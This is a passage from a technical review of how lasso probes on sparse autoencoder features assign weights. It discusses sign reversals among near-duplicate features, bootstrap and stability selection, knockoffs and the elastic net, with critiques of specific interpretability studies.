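AUC depends only on how a probe orders the texts, and very different weights on near-duplicates can give almost the same order. Suppose two features are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.95 within each class, and each has a mean one standard deviation higher in texts with the label. A probe with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ then has an AUC of

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w_1 + w_2}{\sqrt{2\,(w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 1.9\,w_1 w_2)}}\right)$$

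where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Four of the lasso solutions from the earlier two-feature example would have these AUCs:

| Weights | AUC |
|---|---|
| (0.303, 0.103) | 0.762 |
| (0.005, 0.405) | 0.760 |
| (0.544, −0.056) | 0.759 |
| (−0.056, 0.544) | 0.759 |

The last two probes give negative weights to different features, but their AUCs are identical. Across the whole table, AUCs differ by less than 0.004, while an AUC of 0.76 measured on 1,945 texts has a standard error of about 0.011.

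Choosing the penalty by AUC can make the weights less stable. Kantamneni and colleagues tried ten penalty strengths across ten orders of magnitude, so adjacent strengths differ by a factor of about 13. In the two-feature example with covariances of 0.50 and 0.45, the second weight is −0.056 at λ = 0.01 and zero at 13 times that penalty. Under the assumptions above, the larger penalty changes the AUC by only about 0.001. A task with 1,024 texts leaves about 205 for validation, too few to measure that difference reliably. Whether the probe has a negative weight could therefore depend on how the texts are randomly split between training and validation.

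Kantamneni and colleagues also found that SAE width hardly affected AUC, although their widest SAE had about 60 times as many features as their narrowest. As in the comparison by Ghosh and colleagues, similar accuracy is not evidence that two probes rely on the same features.

### Pruning features on shifted data

In eight tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues tested the probes on texts that differed from the training texts, for example by being in another language. SAE probes often performed worse than ordinary logistic regression, possibly because they relied on features with only an accidental connection to the label.

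To test this, they took three tasks on which SAE probes had done badly and kept the eight features with the largest mean differences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described each feature, and OpenAI's o1 ranked the descriptions by relevance to the task. They also told o1 how the test texts would differ from the training texts and asked it to rank features lower if they seemed spurious. They then fitted probes to the top *k* features, for *k* from 8 down to 1.

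On the shifted texts, the one-feature probe had an AUC 0.024 higher than the eight-feature probe for "living room" and 0.052 higher for a task on logical entailment. For the third task, recognising politicians among historical figures, Kantamneni and colleagues write in their main text that AUC "increases" by 0.077 after pruning. This is probably a slip for "decreases", because they conclude from the result that the task needs all eight features, and in both the appendix and the plot caption they describe it as the task where pruning failed.

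Even where pruning helped, it recovered little of the lost accuracy. The AUC of the best "living room" feature fell from about 1.00 in English to 0.64 in French because the feature didn't fire on the French phrase at all. Like a token-specific variant, it is named for a concept, but its activations depend on the language. Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that the features themselves generalised poorly and that spurious correlations weren't the main problem.

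Three of the eight features had AUCs slightly below 0.5 in French. Chance could explain all three, since the test set had only 300 texts, which gives a standard error of about 0.03 if the classes are balanced. If the AUCs use the direction learned in English, they could also mean that the features' association with the label reversed in French. The o1 ranking wasn't a reliable guide to performance in French, since the feature for laboratory objects ranked last but had the highest French AUC.

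The experiment gives only indirect evidence about redundancy. A plot of AUC against *k* doesn't show how the remaining weights changed.

### Ranking features by their persistence across *k*

Feldman and colleagues were more cautious about individual weights. They note that L1 coefficients are biased and depend on how many features enter the probe. They therefore fitted separate probes with *k* = 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256, ranked the features in each by absolute weight, and defined a feature's persistence as its median rank across the fits. Their three datasets covered the civility of public comments at California council meetings, the party behind political advertisements, and attitudes to out-groups in Reddit comments.

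Before fitting, they removed features that fired too often or whose descriptions mentioned things like punctuation or code. These filters remove irrelevant features but not near-duplicates with sensible descriptions.

Persistence can hide a change of sign, as in the earlier example based on Zhao and Yu's three-feature design, where the third feature has a true weight of −0.5. The features' covariances with the label are 1.67, 2.67 and 2.83, so preselection by marginal association admits the third feature first, then the second, then the first. With λ = 0.01 and unlimited data, the lasso gives these results:

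| Features in the probe | Weight on feature 3 | Its position by absolute weight |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +2.82 | 1 |
| 3 and 2 | +1.89 | 1 |
| 3, 2 and 1 | −0.29 | 3 |

Its median position is 1, so the ranking would present it as the most persistent feature without recording the reversal.

Persistence doesn't solve the problem of near-duplicates either, because every fit uses the same texts. The earlier pair had weights of (0.303, 0.103) in one sample and (0.005, 0.405) in another. Adding features that are uncorrelated with this pair doesn't change these weights in a squared-error fit, so the pair's ranking is the same at every *k* within each sample but reversed between the two samples.

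Varying *k* is a useful test of whether a feature keeps its weight as weaker candidates join the probe. Recording the sign in each fit would take almost no extra work and would expose reversals like the one in the table. Detecting an arbitrary choice between near-duplicates requires different samples of texts. Feldman and colleagues use the ranking only to find candidates for later experiments, so the risk is smaller than if the ranking were the final result.

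### How hypothesis generation handles signs and redundancy

Movva and colleagues use an L1 fit to generate hypotheses about what predicts a label. They give the lasso every feature in the dictionary and search for a penalty λ that leaves exactly *H* features with non-zero weights, rather than choosing λ by validation AUC. They set *H* to 20 for their three real datasets, which contain headlines, restaurant reviews and US congressional speeches.

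For the restaurant reviews, the lasso keeps 20 of 1,024 features, which usually takes a fairly strong penalty. That makes opposite signs on near-duplicates less likely, though the choice between them can still be arbitrary. Because the number of features is fixed, keeping two near-duplicates also leaves one fewer place for a feature with different information.

The way Movva and colleagues choose the size of the SAE and the number of features active per text discourages near-duplicates, though they don't remove any directly. They choose the settings for which exactly *H* selected features best predict the label on validation texts, and a selection that includes duplicates should predict it less well. They note that larger settings can give more specific features but may also produce redundant ones.

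For headlines, they combined an SAE of 32 features with one of 256 to capture both broad and specific concepts. This improved validation AUC, but it can also put a parent feature in the same probe as its children. In the earlier example, that arrangement could give "cheers" a negative weight.

Their validation step protects against many of these problems. After GPT-4o turns each selected feature into a description, a smaller model marks whether each held-out text fits it. Movva and colleagues then use these marks in two ways:

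- **Significance.** They regress the label on all 20 descriptions together and count those with a significant coefficient, after correcting for 20 tests.
- **Direction.** They report a separation score, which is the mean label of texts that fit the description minus the mean label of texts that don't.

Of their 60 hypotheses, 45 were significant, compared with at most 24 for any of the three competing methods. The published direction comes from the separation score on new texts, so a wrong sign in the original L1 fit wouldn't carry over to it.

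But the separation score measures a marginal association, while the regression tests a conditional one. "Discusses economic growth" significantly predicted a speaker's party in the regression, although its separation score was only 0.01 in favour of Republicans and its AUC was 0.50. With about 12,000 held-out excerpts, the standard error of that score would be at least 0.009, so even its sign is uncertain. The description seems to help only in combination with the others, much like a suppressor variable, and its regression coefficient could be negative.

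The hypotheses for the restaurant reviews are still highly redundant. Six of the 15 significant ones concern staff or service, including "criticizes the behavior or attitude of staff" and "complains about rude or unprofessional behavior from staff or management". Individually, these six explain 44%, 61%, 30%, 50%, 46% and 50% of the variance in ratings. If they were uncorrelated, they would together explain 281%, but all 20 hypotheses together explain only 75.5%, so the six must overlap heavily.

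All six separation scores are between −2.2 and −2.5 stars, so the marginal associations are clearly negative, but the regression coefficients could still have mixed signs. Movva and colleagues say that counting significant coefficients penalises redundancy. With 10,000 held-out reviews, however, the penalty is mild, because even a small independent contribution can be significant.

They also prove a result about how much predictive value a feature can lose when someone describes it in words. Let *Z* record whether the feature fires and $\hat Z$ whether the text fits the description, and let *S* be the absolute value of the separation score. For a label between 0 and 1,

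$$|S(\hat Z) - S(Z)| \le \frac{1 - \min(\text{recall},\ \text{precision})}{\min(\Pr[\hat Z = 0],\ \Pr[Z = 0])}$$

where recall and precision measure how well the description matches the feature. If both are 0.9, and the feature and the concept are each absent from 90% of texts, the bound is 0.11. Most of the significant separation scores for headlines were between 0.09 and 0.16, so even a very good description could in principle lose most or all of an effect that size. The bound also concerns marginal separation, while the lasso selects features for what they add to a joint prediction. It therefore gives no assurance about a feature that the lasso selects as a suppressor.

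### Claims about direction in other studies

Several recent studies use SAE features to make claims about texts, but not all of these studies rely on the sign of a weight. Peng and colleagues describe an analysis of which features of language-model responses predict human preferences. It found that toxic responses had high win rates. A win rate is a marginal quantity, so this finding doesn't depend on how a lasso divides weight among related features.

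*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) proposes testing many hypotheses based on SAE features. If each test covers one feature, near-duplicates don't compete for weight and can all be significant, but someone still has to recognise that they represent one finding. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* adapts Movva and colleagues' method so that feature selection accounts for chosen covariates. Any coefficient from such a fit is conditional on those covariates as well as on the other features.

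*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looks for linguistic cues of AI-generated text and uses them to build classifiers. In a similar task, Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that distinguished human text from ChatGPT text with an AUC of 0.82. Its automatic description was "statistical or numerical data and measurements", but it fired mostly on full stops and other punctuation. In that dataset, AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop and human texts in a space. A positive weight on the feature would be easy to mistake for evidence that ChatGPT uses more statistics. Resampling the dataset wouldn't correct this, because the formatting difference would be in every resample.

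Other cases are much easier to interpret. A feature for references to women predicted whether a historical figure was male with an AUC of 0.89, and a negative weight on it in a one-feature probe would make sense. With no other features to hold fixed, the weight's sign is the direction of the feature's marginal association with the label.

### The missing measurement of sign reversals

No published study appears to have measured how often L1 weights on SAE features change sign when a researcher resamples the texts. The closest work is a forum post, *preliminary results on building graphs from saes*, which uses the lasso to predict each SAE feature from the others. The resulting graphs contained small groups of linked features that were stable under resampling and often made linguistic sense. The links only weakly matched the similarity of the features' directions. The post, which its author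 presents as a proof of concept, suggests that relations among features can be stable, but it doesn't test the weights of a probe that predicts a label.

A direct test could reuse the tasks and dictionaries from Kantamneni and colleagues. For each task, a researcher would draw perhaps 200 resamples of the training texts and repeat the preselection, the choice of penalty and the fit on each. The result for each feature is its signed selection frequency: the shares of fits in which its weight is positive ($p_+$), negative ($p_-$) and zero. If two independent fits both select the feature, the chance that they disagree about its sign is

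$$\frac{2\,p_+\,p_-}{(p_+ + p_-)^2}$$

Suppose a feature has a positive weight in 30% of fits, a negative weight in 10% and zero in the rest. Two fits drawn independently from those with a nonzero weight would then disagree in sign 37.5% of the time. Reporting only that the probe selects the feature in 40% of fits would hide this disagreement.

With three SAE widths and two values of *k*, the 113 tasks would need 135,600 resampled fits, each at ten penalties. The compute is manageable because each probe has at most 128 features and the language model needs to process each text only once.

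Rare features can change sign simply because few texts contain them, so a high reversal rate wouldn't by itself show that redundancy was the cause. To control for rarity, the researcher could compare features that have near-duplicates with equally rare features that don't. The researcher could also create near-duplicates by copying a feature and adding a known amount of noise. If competition between features causes the reversals, they should become more common once the copies are added, and their frequency should depend on the correlation and the penalty roughly as the two-feature formulas predict.

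The researcher should also repeat the test with a fixed penalty, since choosing a new one in each resample can itself change signs. Comparing the two versions would show how much of the instability comes from the texts and how much from the choice of penalty.

It would also help to include tasks where the researcher knows how the label was made. Movva and colleagues built one from Wikipedia articles, labeling an article positive if it was on one of the five most common topics, so each of those topics is evidence for the label by construction. If a feature that tracks one of them often gets a negative weight, the likely cause is another feature in the probe, such as a parent feature that already covers the topic.

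## Bootstrap resampling and stability selection

A researcher usually has only one set of labelled texts, but can use the bootstrap to see how much a probe's weights depend on that set. The bootstrap draws texts from the set at random, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original. Some texts appear several times in the new sample, and about 37% don't appear at all.

### A bootstrap for an L1 probe

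Each resample involves five steps:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample of texts together with their labels.
2. Repeat the preselection of features and the choice of penalty on this sample.
3. Fit the L1 probe and convert the weights back to the features' original units.
4. Record every feature's weight, entering zero if preselection or the penalty removed the feature.
5. For each set of related features, calculate the group total on a fixed set of reference texts.

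After a few hundred resamples, the researcher can report each feature's signed selection frequency, the standard deviation of its weight and the standard deviation of each group total. If the weights vary widely but their group total doesn't, the features are probably substituting for each other.

These results still depend on the original sample. Take two equally good near-duplicates with a correlation of 0.95 and a true covariance of 0.5 with the label. With 250 texts, label noise of variance 1 and λ = 0.1, the approximate selection frequencies depend on how far apart the two covariances are in the original sample:

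| Difference in the original sample | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 84% |
| 0.02 | 98% | 51% |
| 0.04 | nearly 100% | 17% |

In the first row, each weight has a standard deviation of about 0.15, compared with 0.06 for their total. The two features' frequencies differ by at least 0.02 by chance in about a third of samples, and by at least 0.04 in about 5%, so unequal frequencies don't prove that one near-duplicate is better than the other.

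### Which steps to repeat

Preselection and the choice of penalty both use the labels, so the researcher should repeat both in every resample. If the researcher preselects 16 features once, a near-duplicate ranked 17th can never replace any of them, and the weights will look more stable than they are.

When the penalty is chosen inside a bootstrap sample, copies of the same text can end up in both the training and validation sets. Some validation texts are then also training texts, which favours weak penalties, and weak penalties allow near-duplicate features to have weights of opposite sign. Splitting the original texts into training and validation sets first, then resampling each set separately, avoids this.

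The bootstrap should also draw related texts together. Comments from the same council meeting tend to resemble each other, so drawing them one at a time overstates how much independent evidence they provide. Drawing whole meetings gives a more realistic spread of probe weights.

### Bootstrap intervals when the true weight is zero

For lasso weights, a 95% confidence interval made by cutting off the lowest and highest 2.5% of the bootstrap weights can have true coverage quite different from 95%.

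*Higher Order Refinements by Bootstrap in Lasso and other Penalized Regression Methods* (Das, Chatterjee and Lahiri, 2019) cites a 2010 proof by Chatterjee and Lahiri that the usual residual bootstrap fails when some true weights are zero. This bootstrap keeps the features fixed and creates new labels by adding randomly drawn residuals to the lasso's predictions.

A case with one feature shows what goes wrong. Suppose that a standardised feature has a true weight of zero, the label noise has variance 1 and λ = 1/√*n*. The feature's sample covariance with the label is then *u*/√*n*, where *u* is approximately a standard normal variable. The lasso gives the feature a weight of zero whenever *u* is between −1 and 1, which happens in 68% of samples. A bootstrap should reproduce that 68%, but its answer depends on *u*:

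| *u* in the original sample | Zero weights, residual bootstrap | Zero weights, resampling whole texts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68% | 62% |
| 2 | 48% | 16% |
| 3 | 16% | 2% |

The residual bootstrap treats the fitted weight as the true one. If that weight isn't zero, the feature has an effect in the simulated data, even if the weight arose by chance. Chance weights shrink as the sample grows, but so does the noise in the resamples, so the percentages are the same for any large *n*.

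Resampling whole texts, as in the five steps above, has a similar problem. In this example, its 95% interval contains the true weight 99.7% of the time when that weight is zero, but only 83% of the time when it is large, because the penalty pulls every resampled weight towards zero.

Chatterjee and Lahiri proposed a repair in 2011. According to *Monte Carlo Simulation for Lasso-Type Problems by Estimator Augmentation* (2014), it sets small lasso weights to zero before creating the new labels, and it works when the number of features stays fixed as the sample grows. In the example, a cut-off that removed the chance weight would bring the share of zeros back to 68%. The repair is hard to apply to a probe, however, because adding a residual to a predicted probability doesn't produce a yes/no label. The cut-off could also remove small but real weights when near-duplicates split a weight between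 them. It is safer to present the bootstrap spread as a description of instability than as a confidence interval.

### Keeping only features that every fit selects

Bolasso (Bach, 2008) selects features by fitting the lasso to *m* bootstrap samples and keeping only the features with a non-zero weight in every fit. It then re-estimates the weights of those features without a penalty. Bach used *m* = 128 in most simulations.

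When λ shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, the probability that the lasso gives every relevant feature the correct sign approaches 1 exponentially fast. The weights on irrelevant features remain random, and every combination of positive, negative and zero weights has a probability that stays above zero. An irrelevant feature is therefore likely to be missing from at least one of many fits, which is how the method distinguishes it from a relevant one.

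Bach proved that Bolasso selects exactly the right features with a probability approaching 1 as *n* and *m* grow, provided that log *m* grows more slowly than *n*. This holds even when the irrepresentable condition fails. In a simulation of such a case, with 1,000 observations and 8 relevant features out of 16, the lasso did not reliably select exactly the right set at any penalty, but Bolasso did so over a range of penalties. *Model-Consistent Sparse Estimation through the Bootstrap* (Bach, 2009) added a two-step version for high-dimensional data.

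The proof excludes exact duplicates, but near-duplicates are still a problem in practice. A feature with a 99% chance of being selected in each resample has only a 28% chance of being selected in all 128. At 95% per resample, that chance falls to about 0.1%. Bolasso would therefore almost certainly discard both near-duplicates, which were each selected in 84% of resamples, even though every fit used at least one of them. With enough texts, the lasso would select both every time, but the number of texts required rises as their correlation approaches 1.

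### Stability selection

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, proposed a less strict rule:

1. Draw half the texts at random without replacement.
2. Fit the lasso to them and list the features with non-zero weights.
3. Repeat this about 100 times.
4. Keep the features that appear in at least a share *t* of the lists.

They found that the results changed little for *t* between 0.6 and 0.9. The procedure can also use a range of penalties and judge each feature by its highest selection frequency across them.

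Half-samples behave much like bootstrap samples. For a quantity with variance σ², the mean of a random half varies around the mean of the full sample with variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n/2}\left(1 - \frac{1}{2}\right) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

which is also the variance of a bootstrap mean.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested stability selection on 115 bacterial samples with measurements of 4,088 genes. The target was the rate of vitamin B2 production. They left six genes associated with the target unchanged and shuffled the others across samples, which made the shuffled genes irrelevant to the target. An ordinary lasso with a cross-validated penalty selected 14 of the shuffled genes. With stability selection, the first four genes to stand out were all unshuffled.

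The number of resamples seems to matter little beyond 100. *Stability Selection and Consensus Clustering in R* (Bodinier, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2025) reports results for one simulated dataset with 50 features, 15 of them relevant. Stability selection found 13 of the relevant features with 10 resamples and 14 with either 100 or 1,000, and it never selected an irrelevant feature.

### The bound on false selections

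Let *p* be the number of features and *q* the average number that the lasso selects in a half-sample. Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that, for *t* above 0.5, the expected number of false selections is at most

$$\frac{q^2}{(2t - 1)\,p}$$

For a probe with 128 features, an average of 8 selected per fit and a threshold of 0.75, this is

$$\frac{8^2}{(2 \times 0.75 - 1) \times 128} = 1$$

Raising the threshold to 0.9 lowers the bound to about 0.6. Doubling *q* to 16 raises it to 4.

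The proof is easiest to follow with complementary half-samples, which *Variable selection with error control* (Shah and Samworth, 2011) introduced. This method splits the texts into two halves, fits the lasso to each, and repeats this with new splits. If a feature appears in at least 75% of the fits, both halves must have selected it in at least 50% of the splits. For a general threshold *t*, that fraction is 2*t* − 1. Suppose that an irrelevant feature has at most an average chance of selection, 8/128 = 1/16. The halves don't overlap, so they select it independently, and the chance that both do is at most 1/256. By Markov's inequality, the chance that this happens in at least half of the splits is at most (1/256)/0.5 = 1/128. There are at most 128 irrelevant features, so the expected number that reach the 75% threshold is at most 1.

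The bound needs two assumptions:

- **Better than guessing:** the lasso must be at least as good as random selection at favouring relevant features. This is a weak requirement.
- **Exchangeability:** all irrelevant features must have the same chance of selection, and so must all pairs, triples and larger sets of them. This is a strong requirement.

SAE features are unlikely to be exchangeable. They fire at very different rates, which affects their chance of selection even after standardising. An irrelevant near-duplicate of a relevant feature is also much more likely to enter the probe than an unrelated feature. Meinshausen and Bühlmann acknowledge that exchangeability is not guaranteed in real data, though the bound held up well in their numerical examples.

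Shah and Samworth prove a bound that needs neither assumption and holds for any number of splits. It limits the average number of selected features that have a low selection probability in a half-sample, rather than the number of irrelevant ones. With the numbers above, stability selection keeps on average at most one feature whose selection probability is 1/16 or less. If the distribution of selection frequencies has a single peak, this limit falls to about 0.51 with 50 splits.

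An irrelevant near-duplicate that enters 80% of fits isn't a low-probability feature, so the new bound doesn't cover it. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) describes this as the drawback of dropping the assumptions. Shah and Samworth also give a bound on how many high-probability features the method misses, but only for thresholds below 0.5.

Preselection can break both bounds. *2D Stability Selection* (2026) adds random noise to the features to help exclude correlated irrelevant ones. Its error bound requires each fit to use only its own half-sample, with any tuning fixed in advance or based on that half alone. If someone uses all the labels to pick the best 128 features, the irrelevant ones among them were picked because they matched these labels by chance, and both halves can then share the same chance match.

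Preselecting features on separate texts solves this and leaves *p* at 128. Repeating the preselection in each half-sample also solves it, but *p* is then the size of the whole dictionary. With 16,000 features, the original bound falls to 0.008, which is far too low if most of those features are dead or too rare for the probe ever to select. If only 128 have a realistic chance of being selected, the relevant bound is still about 1.

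### Counting signs

Standard stability selection ignores sign. *Comparison of the LASSO and Integrative LASSO with Penalty Factors (IPF-LASSO) methods* (2024) defines a feature's selection probability as the proportion of fits in which its weight differs from zero. Counting positive and negative weights separately takes no extra fits. Here are three invented features with a threshold of 0.75:

| Feature | Positive | Negative | Zero | Passes, ignoring sign | Passes with one sign |
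|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 0% | 18% | yes | yes |
| B | 45% | 35% | 20% | yes | no |
| C | 25% | 0% | 75% | no | no |

Feature B is useful to the probe, but the sign of its weight is unstable. Feature C fails both tests, although its weight is positive whenever the lasso selects it.

Shah and Samworth's theorem applies to any selection procedure, so it also works for signed counts. Treating "A with a positive weight" and "A with a negative weight" as separate candidates turns 128 features into 256 candidates. With *q* = 8 and *t* = 0.75, the procedure then reports on average at most 0.5 signed results whose probability of being selected in a half-sample is 1/32 or less. This protects against signs that appear by luck, but not against suppressors, whose signs can be perfectly stable and still misleading.

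Stability selection doesn't produce a final set of weights. Bodinier and colleagues fit a ridge regression, which penalises squared weights, on the selected features. The signs of the ridge weights can differ from those in the lasso fits, so anyone reporting signs should say which fit they come from.

### Vote splitting

Suppose four features are interchangeable and the lasso always selects exactly one of them. If the original sample favours none of them, each has a selection frequency of about 0.25, so all four fall below a threshold of 0.6, even though the probe uses their shared concept in every fit.

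Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would keep them, but the bound on false selections requires a threshold above 0.5. When every fit selects just one member of a group, at most one member can appear in more than half of the fits. The R package by Bodinier and colleagues sets the penalty and threshold automatically, and the threshold can fall below 0.5, as in one of their examples (0.45). This could keep some split features, but the bound would not apply.

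The problem depends on how similar the features are. For the earlier pair with a true covariance of 0.5, using 250 texts and λ = 0.1, fits to half-samples often select both features when their correlation is 0.95, and each feature appears in about 77% of fits on average. At a correlation of 0.999, the average is about 54%, but the two frequencies are usually unequal in any one original sample because one covariance is larger by chance. Both features miss a threshold of 0.6 in only about 9% of original samples, and in the rest exactly one passes, with chance determining which. At a threshold of 0.75, both miss in about 41% of original samples.

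Faletto and Bien demonstrated vote splitting in a simulation with 200 observations and 100 features:

- Ten features were proxies for a hidden variable, and each had a correlation of 0.9 with it.
- Ten independent features had weaker effects on the label.
- The other 80 were noise.

If the proxies' errors are independent, the correlation between any two proxies is only 0.9² = 0.81, so vote splitting doesn't require near-copies when there are ten candidates. Any one proxy would have been the best single feature for prediction, but in the plotted dataset the proxies were selected less often than many of the weak features. Across 1,000 simulations, features ranked by stability selection predicted new data worse than the lasso's own selections at most model sizes.

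Faletto and Bien's theorem about two equally good proxies implies that stability selection tends to rank both below a directly observed feature with a smaller effect. Changing the threshold can't correct this ranking, because any threshold low enough to admit the proxies also admits the weaker features ranked above them. Faletto and Bien's remedy, cluster stability selection, counts how often a fit selects at least one member of a group.

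### Random and ranked penalties

Meinshausen and Bühlmann also proposed the randomised lasso, which multiplies each feature's penalty by a random factor in every fit. In the vitamin data, with factors of up to 5, all six unshuffled genes stood out before any shuffled one. Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that the randomised lasso, combined with stability selection, can recover the relevant features even when the irrepresentable condition does not hold.

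But the theorem is of little use for a small probe, because it requires every sufficiently small set of features to be far from redundant. With at least seven relevant features, as the theorem assumes, this condition requires at least about 4,000 features and 4,000 texts, even if the features are uncorrelated. A single pair with a correlation of 0.95 raises both minimums to nearly 700,000. Random penalties also treat interchangeable features alike, so selections are still split between them.

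Nouraie and colleagues argue that random penalties may add variability, and their Stable Lasso, described earlier, bases each penalty on the feature's rank instead. This works only if the ranking places each relevant feature above the irrelevant features that resemble it. They used stability selection to measure how consistently the Stable Lasso and existing methods, including the randomised lasso, chose the same features on simulated and real data. They call the results highly promising, particularly compared with slower methods that use more complex penalties, and report that their conclusions held for different ways of turning ranks into penalties.

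How much this helps near-duplicates depends on their rank. The features ranked first and second have penalty factors of 0 and 0.5, while those ranked 30th and 31st have factors of 0.967 and 0.968. At λ = 0.1, the last two penalties differ by only about 0.0001, which is far too little to decide between two features whose covariances differ by about 0.02 by chance.

The lighter penalties on features near the top of the ranking also make opposite signs more likely. If two near-duplicates with covariances of 0.50 and 0.45 rank first and second, the second gets a negative weight for any λ below 0.05 in the Stable Lasso, but only for λ below about 0.013 in the ordinary lasso. The Stable Lasso can therefore stabilise which features a probe selects while making their signs harder to interpret.

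### A sign test on features from neural recordings

Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025) used the bootstrap to test the signs of weights on SAE features in *Beyond Black Boxes*. They studied a transformer trained on recordings from mouse visual cortex. Their SAE had 192 features, and the probe predicted which genetic type of neuron a recording came from. They fitted the probe to many bootstrap samples. For each feature, they calculated the share of weights whose sign differed from that of the mean weight, and called the feature significant if this share was below a threshold.

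The test addresses the right question, but several details weaken it:

- **The threshold is lenient.** They call the share a two-sided p-value, but it covers only one side. A feature with a true weight of zero would fall below 0.05 about 10% of the time, or roughly 19 times in 192 features. At 0.01, the figure is about 4. The main text gives the threshold as 0.01 and the appendix as 0.05.
- **The resamples ignore recording sessions.** Their cross-validation keeps each session together, but the bootstrap draws individual time points. Neighbouring time points are probably similar, so the signs may look more stable than they would in new sessions.
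- **The type of weight is unclear.** The main text seems to describe a separate regression for each feature, which would measure marginal associations. The appendix fits all the features together, which gives conditional ones.

They also used an L2 (squared-weight) penalty, which rarely sets a weight to zero and tends to share weight between near-duplicates, so their results don't show how stable the signs of an L1 probe would be. Their test would even be misleading for an L1 probe, because it doesn't count a weight of zero as a disagreement. A feature with a positive weight in 3 of 100 fits and zero in the other 97 would get a p-value of 0. Signed selection frequencies avoid this mistake by reporting the zeros.

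Freeman and colleagues also ablated the features associated with one type of neuron. Accuracy for that type fell from 0.73 to 0.56, while accuracy for the other type didn't change significantly. This result supports selecting those features as a group, but it doesn't test the sign of each weight.

### Knockoffs on Pythia-70M

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, took a different approach to false selections. The study used 4,096 film-review sentences, labelled positive or negative, and an SAE with 32,768 features trained on the language model Pythia-70M. Enkhbayar kept the 512 most active features and created a "knockoff" of each, an artificial feature that should have the same correlations with the other features but no additional information about the label.

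An L1 probe then received all 1,024 real and artificial features. The score for each real feature was

$$W_j = |w_j| - |\tilde w_j|$$

where $\tilde w_j$ is the weight on its knockoff. If a real feature adds nothing, it should be as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of large negative scores therefore estimates how many large positive scores are due to chance. Enkhbayar aimed for a false discovery rate of at most 10% and selected the 129 features with scores of at least 0.158. For the method to allow this, no more than 11 features can have had scores of −0.158 or below.

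The score uses absolute weights, so it doesn't capture their sign. A feature could have a positive weight with one set of knockoffs and a negative weight with another, and score high both times. Knockoffs contain random noise, and Enkhbayar used a single random seed, so the study doesn't show whether a new draw would select the same 129 features.

The guarantee on false discoveries depends on the knockoffs being statistically indistinguishable from the real features. Enkhbayar generates them as if the activations were Gaussian. But real SAE activations are never negative and are often exactly zero, while the noise added to the knockoffs makes them almost never exactly zero. Enkhbayar mentions the Gaussian approximation in the abstract but claims in the introduction that the guarantee needs no assumption of normality. The approximation might still work well enough in practice, which one could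 test by creating artificial labels from a known set of features and counting the false discoveries.

Near-duplicates cause a different problem. The setting *s* controls how much the knockoffs differ from the originals, and Enkhbayar uses the same *s* for every feature. For features with variance 1, the correlation between an original and its knockoff is about 1 − *s*. If two of the features have a correlation *r*, *s* can be at most about 2(1 − *r*). One pair with a correlation of 0.95 therefore raises the correlation between every feature and its knockoff to about 0.9, and a pair with a correlation of 0.99 raises it to about 0.98. The L1 probe must then select between each feature and a near-duplicate that the study itself created, which makes real effects harder to detect.

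The study centres the features but doesn't standardise them before this step, so a single feature with very small variance can also force *s* down. If the method's error control held, the 129 selections suggest it kept some power.

The results don't establish Enkhbayar's claim that about 75% of the examined features carry no information relevant to sentiment, since a feature can miss the threshold because the test lacks power. Knockoffs also test whether a feature adds information beyond all the others, so two exact duplicates of an excellent sentiment feature would both count as irrelevant because neither adds anything to the other. Enkhbayar also describes features with very negative scores as misleading, but the method should produce some such scores by chance.

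### Resampling with a fixed dictionary

All these methods vary the texts, the penalties or the artificial features but keep the SAE fixed. With enough texts and a weak penalty, the "thanks" feature from the earlier parent-and-child example would get a negative weight in nearly every bootstrap resample with the ordinary dictionary, and a positive weight in nearly every one with absorption. Both signs would be correct for their respective dictionaries.

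A researcher would have to repeat the whole bootstrap with SAEs from several training seeds to include this source of variation. Freeman and colleagues did something similar for one finding, using eight separately trained SAEs. Negative weights for predicting an image's orientation were consistently more common among features associated with one type of neuron than among those associated with the other. Because this comparison is based on the signs of weights across a group, it doesn't require any individual feature to reappear in each SAE.

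Another option is to change the dictionary. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* pooled features from many training runs, removed duplicates and built new SAEs from the features that recurred across seeds. After further tuning, the SAEs with more stable features also tended to reconstruct the activations better. A probe on such a dictionary would depend less on features that exist in only one training run, but the weight on a recurring feature could still change sign if the features around it were different.

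## Grouping related features before reading their weights

If resampling shows that weight shifts among near-duplicate features but their combined contribution is stable, a researcher can treat them as a group instead of reporting each weight separately. The researcher can change the penalty so that related features share weight, select whole groups at once, or fit the probe as usual and count the results by group.

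### The elastic net

Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, proposed adding a penalty on squared weights (an L2 penalty) to the lasso. In the notation of the earlier two-feature example, the elastic net minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{mean}\,(y - w_1 z_1 - w_2 z_2)^2 + \lambda\,(|w_1| + |w_2|) + \tfrac{\lambda_2}{2}\,(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$$

The squared term favours equal weights. The pairs (0.4, 0) and (0.2, 0.2) have the same sum, but their sums of squares are 0.16 and 0.08. Exact duplicates therefore always get identical weights. For near-duplicates with positive weights, the balance equations give

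$$w_1 + w_2 = \frac{c_1 + c_2 - 2\lambda}{1 + r + \lambda_2}, \qquad w_1 - w_2 = \frac{c_1 - c_2}{1 - r + \lambda_2}$$

At a correlation of 0.95, an L2 penalty of 0.5 reduces the factor that multiplies any difference between the covariances from 20 to 1.8. Here are the weights for two of the earlier samples, with an L1 penalty of 0.1:

| Covariances with the label | Lasso | Elastic net, $\lambda_2$ = 0.5 |
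|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.49) | (0.303, 0.103) | (0.170, 0.152) |
| (0.49, 0.51) | (0.005, 0.405) | (0.145, 0.181) |

The larger weight still moves from one feature to the other, but nobody would conclude from the elastic-net weights that one feature matters and the other doesn't. (Zou and Hastie multiply the final weights by $1 + \lambda_2$ to undo some of the shrinkage. This would make every elastic-net weight in the table 50% larger without changing any signs.)

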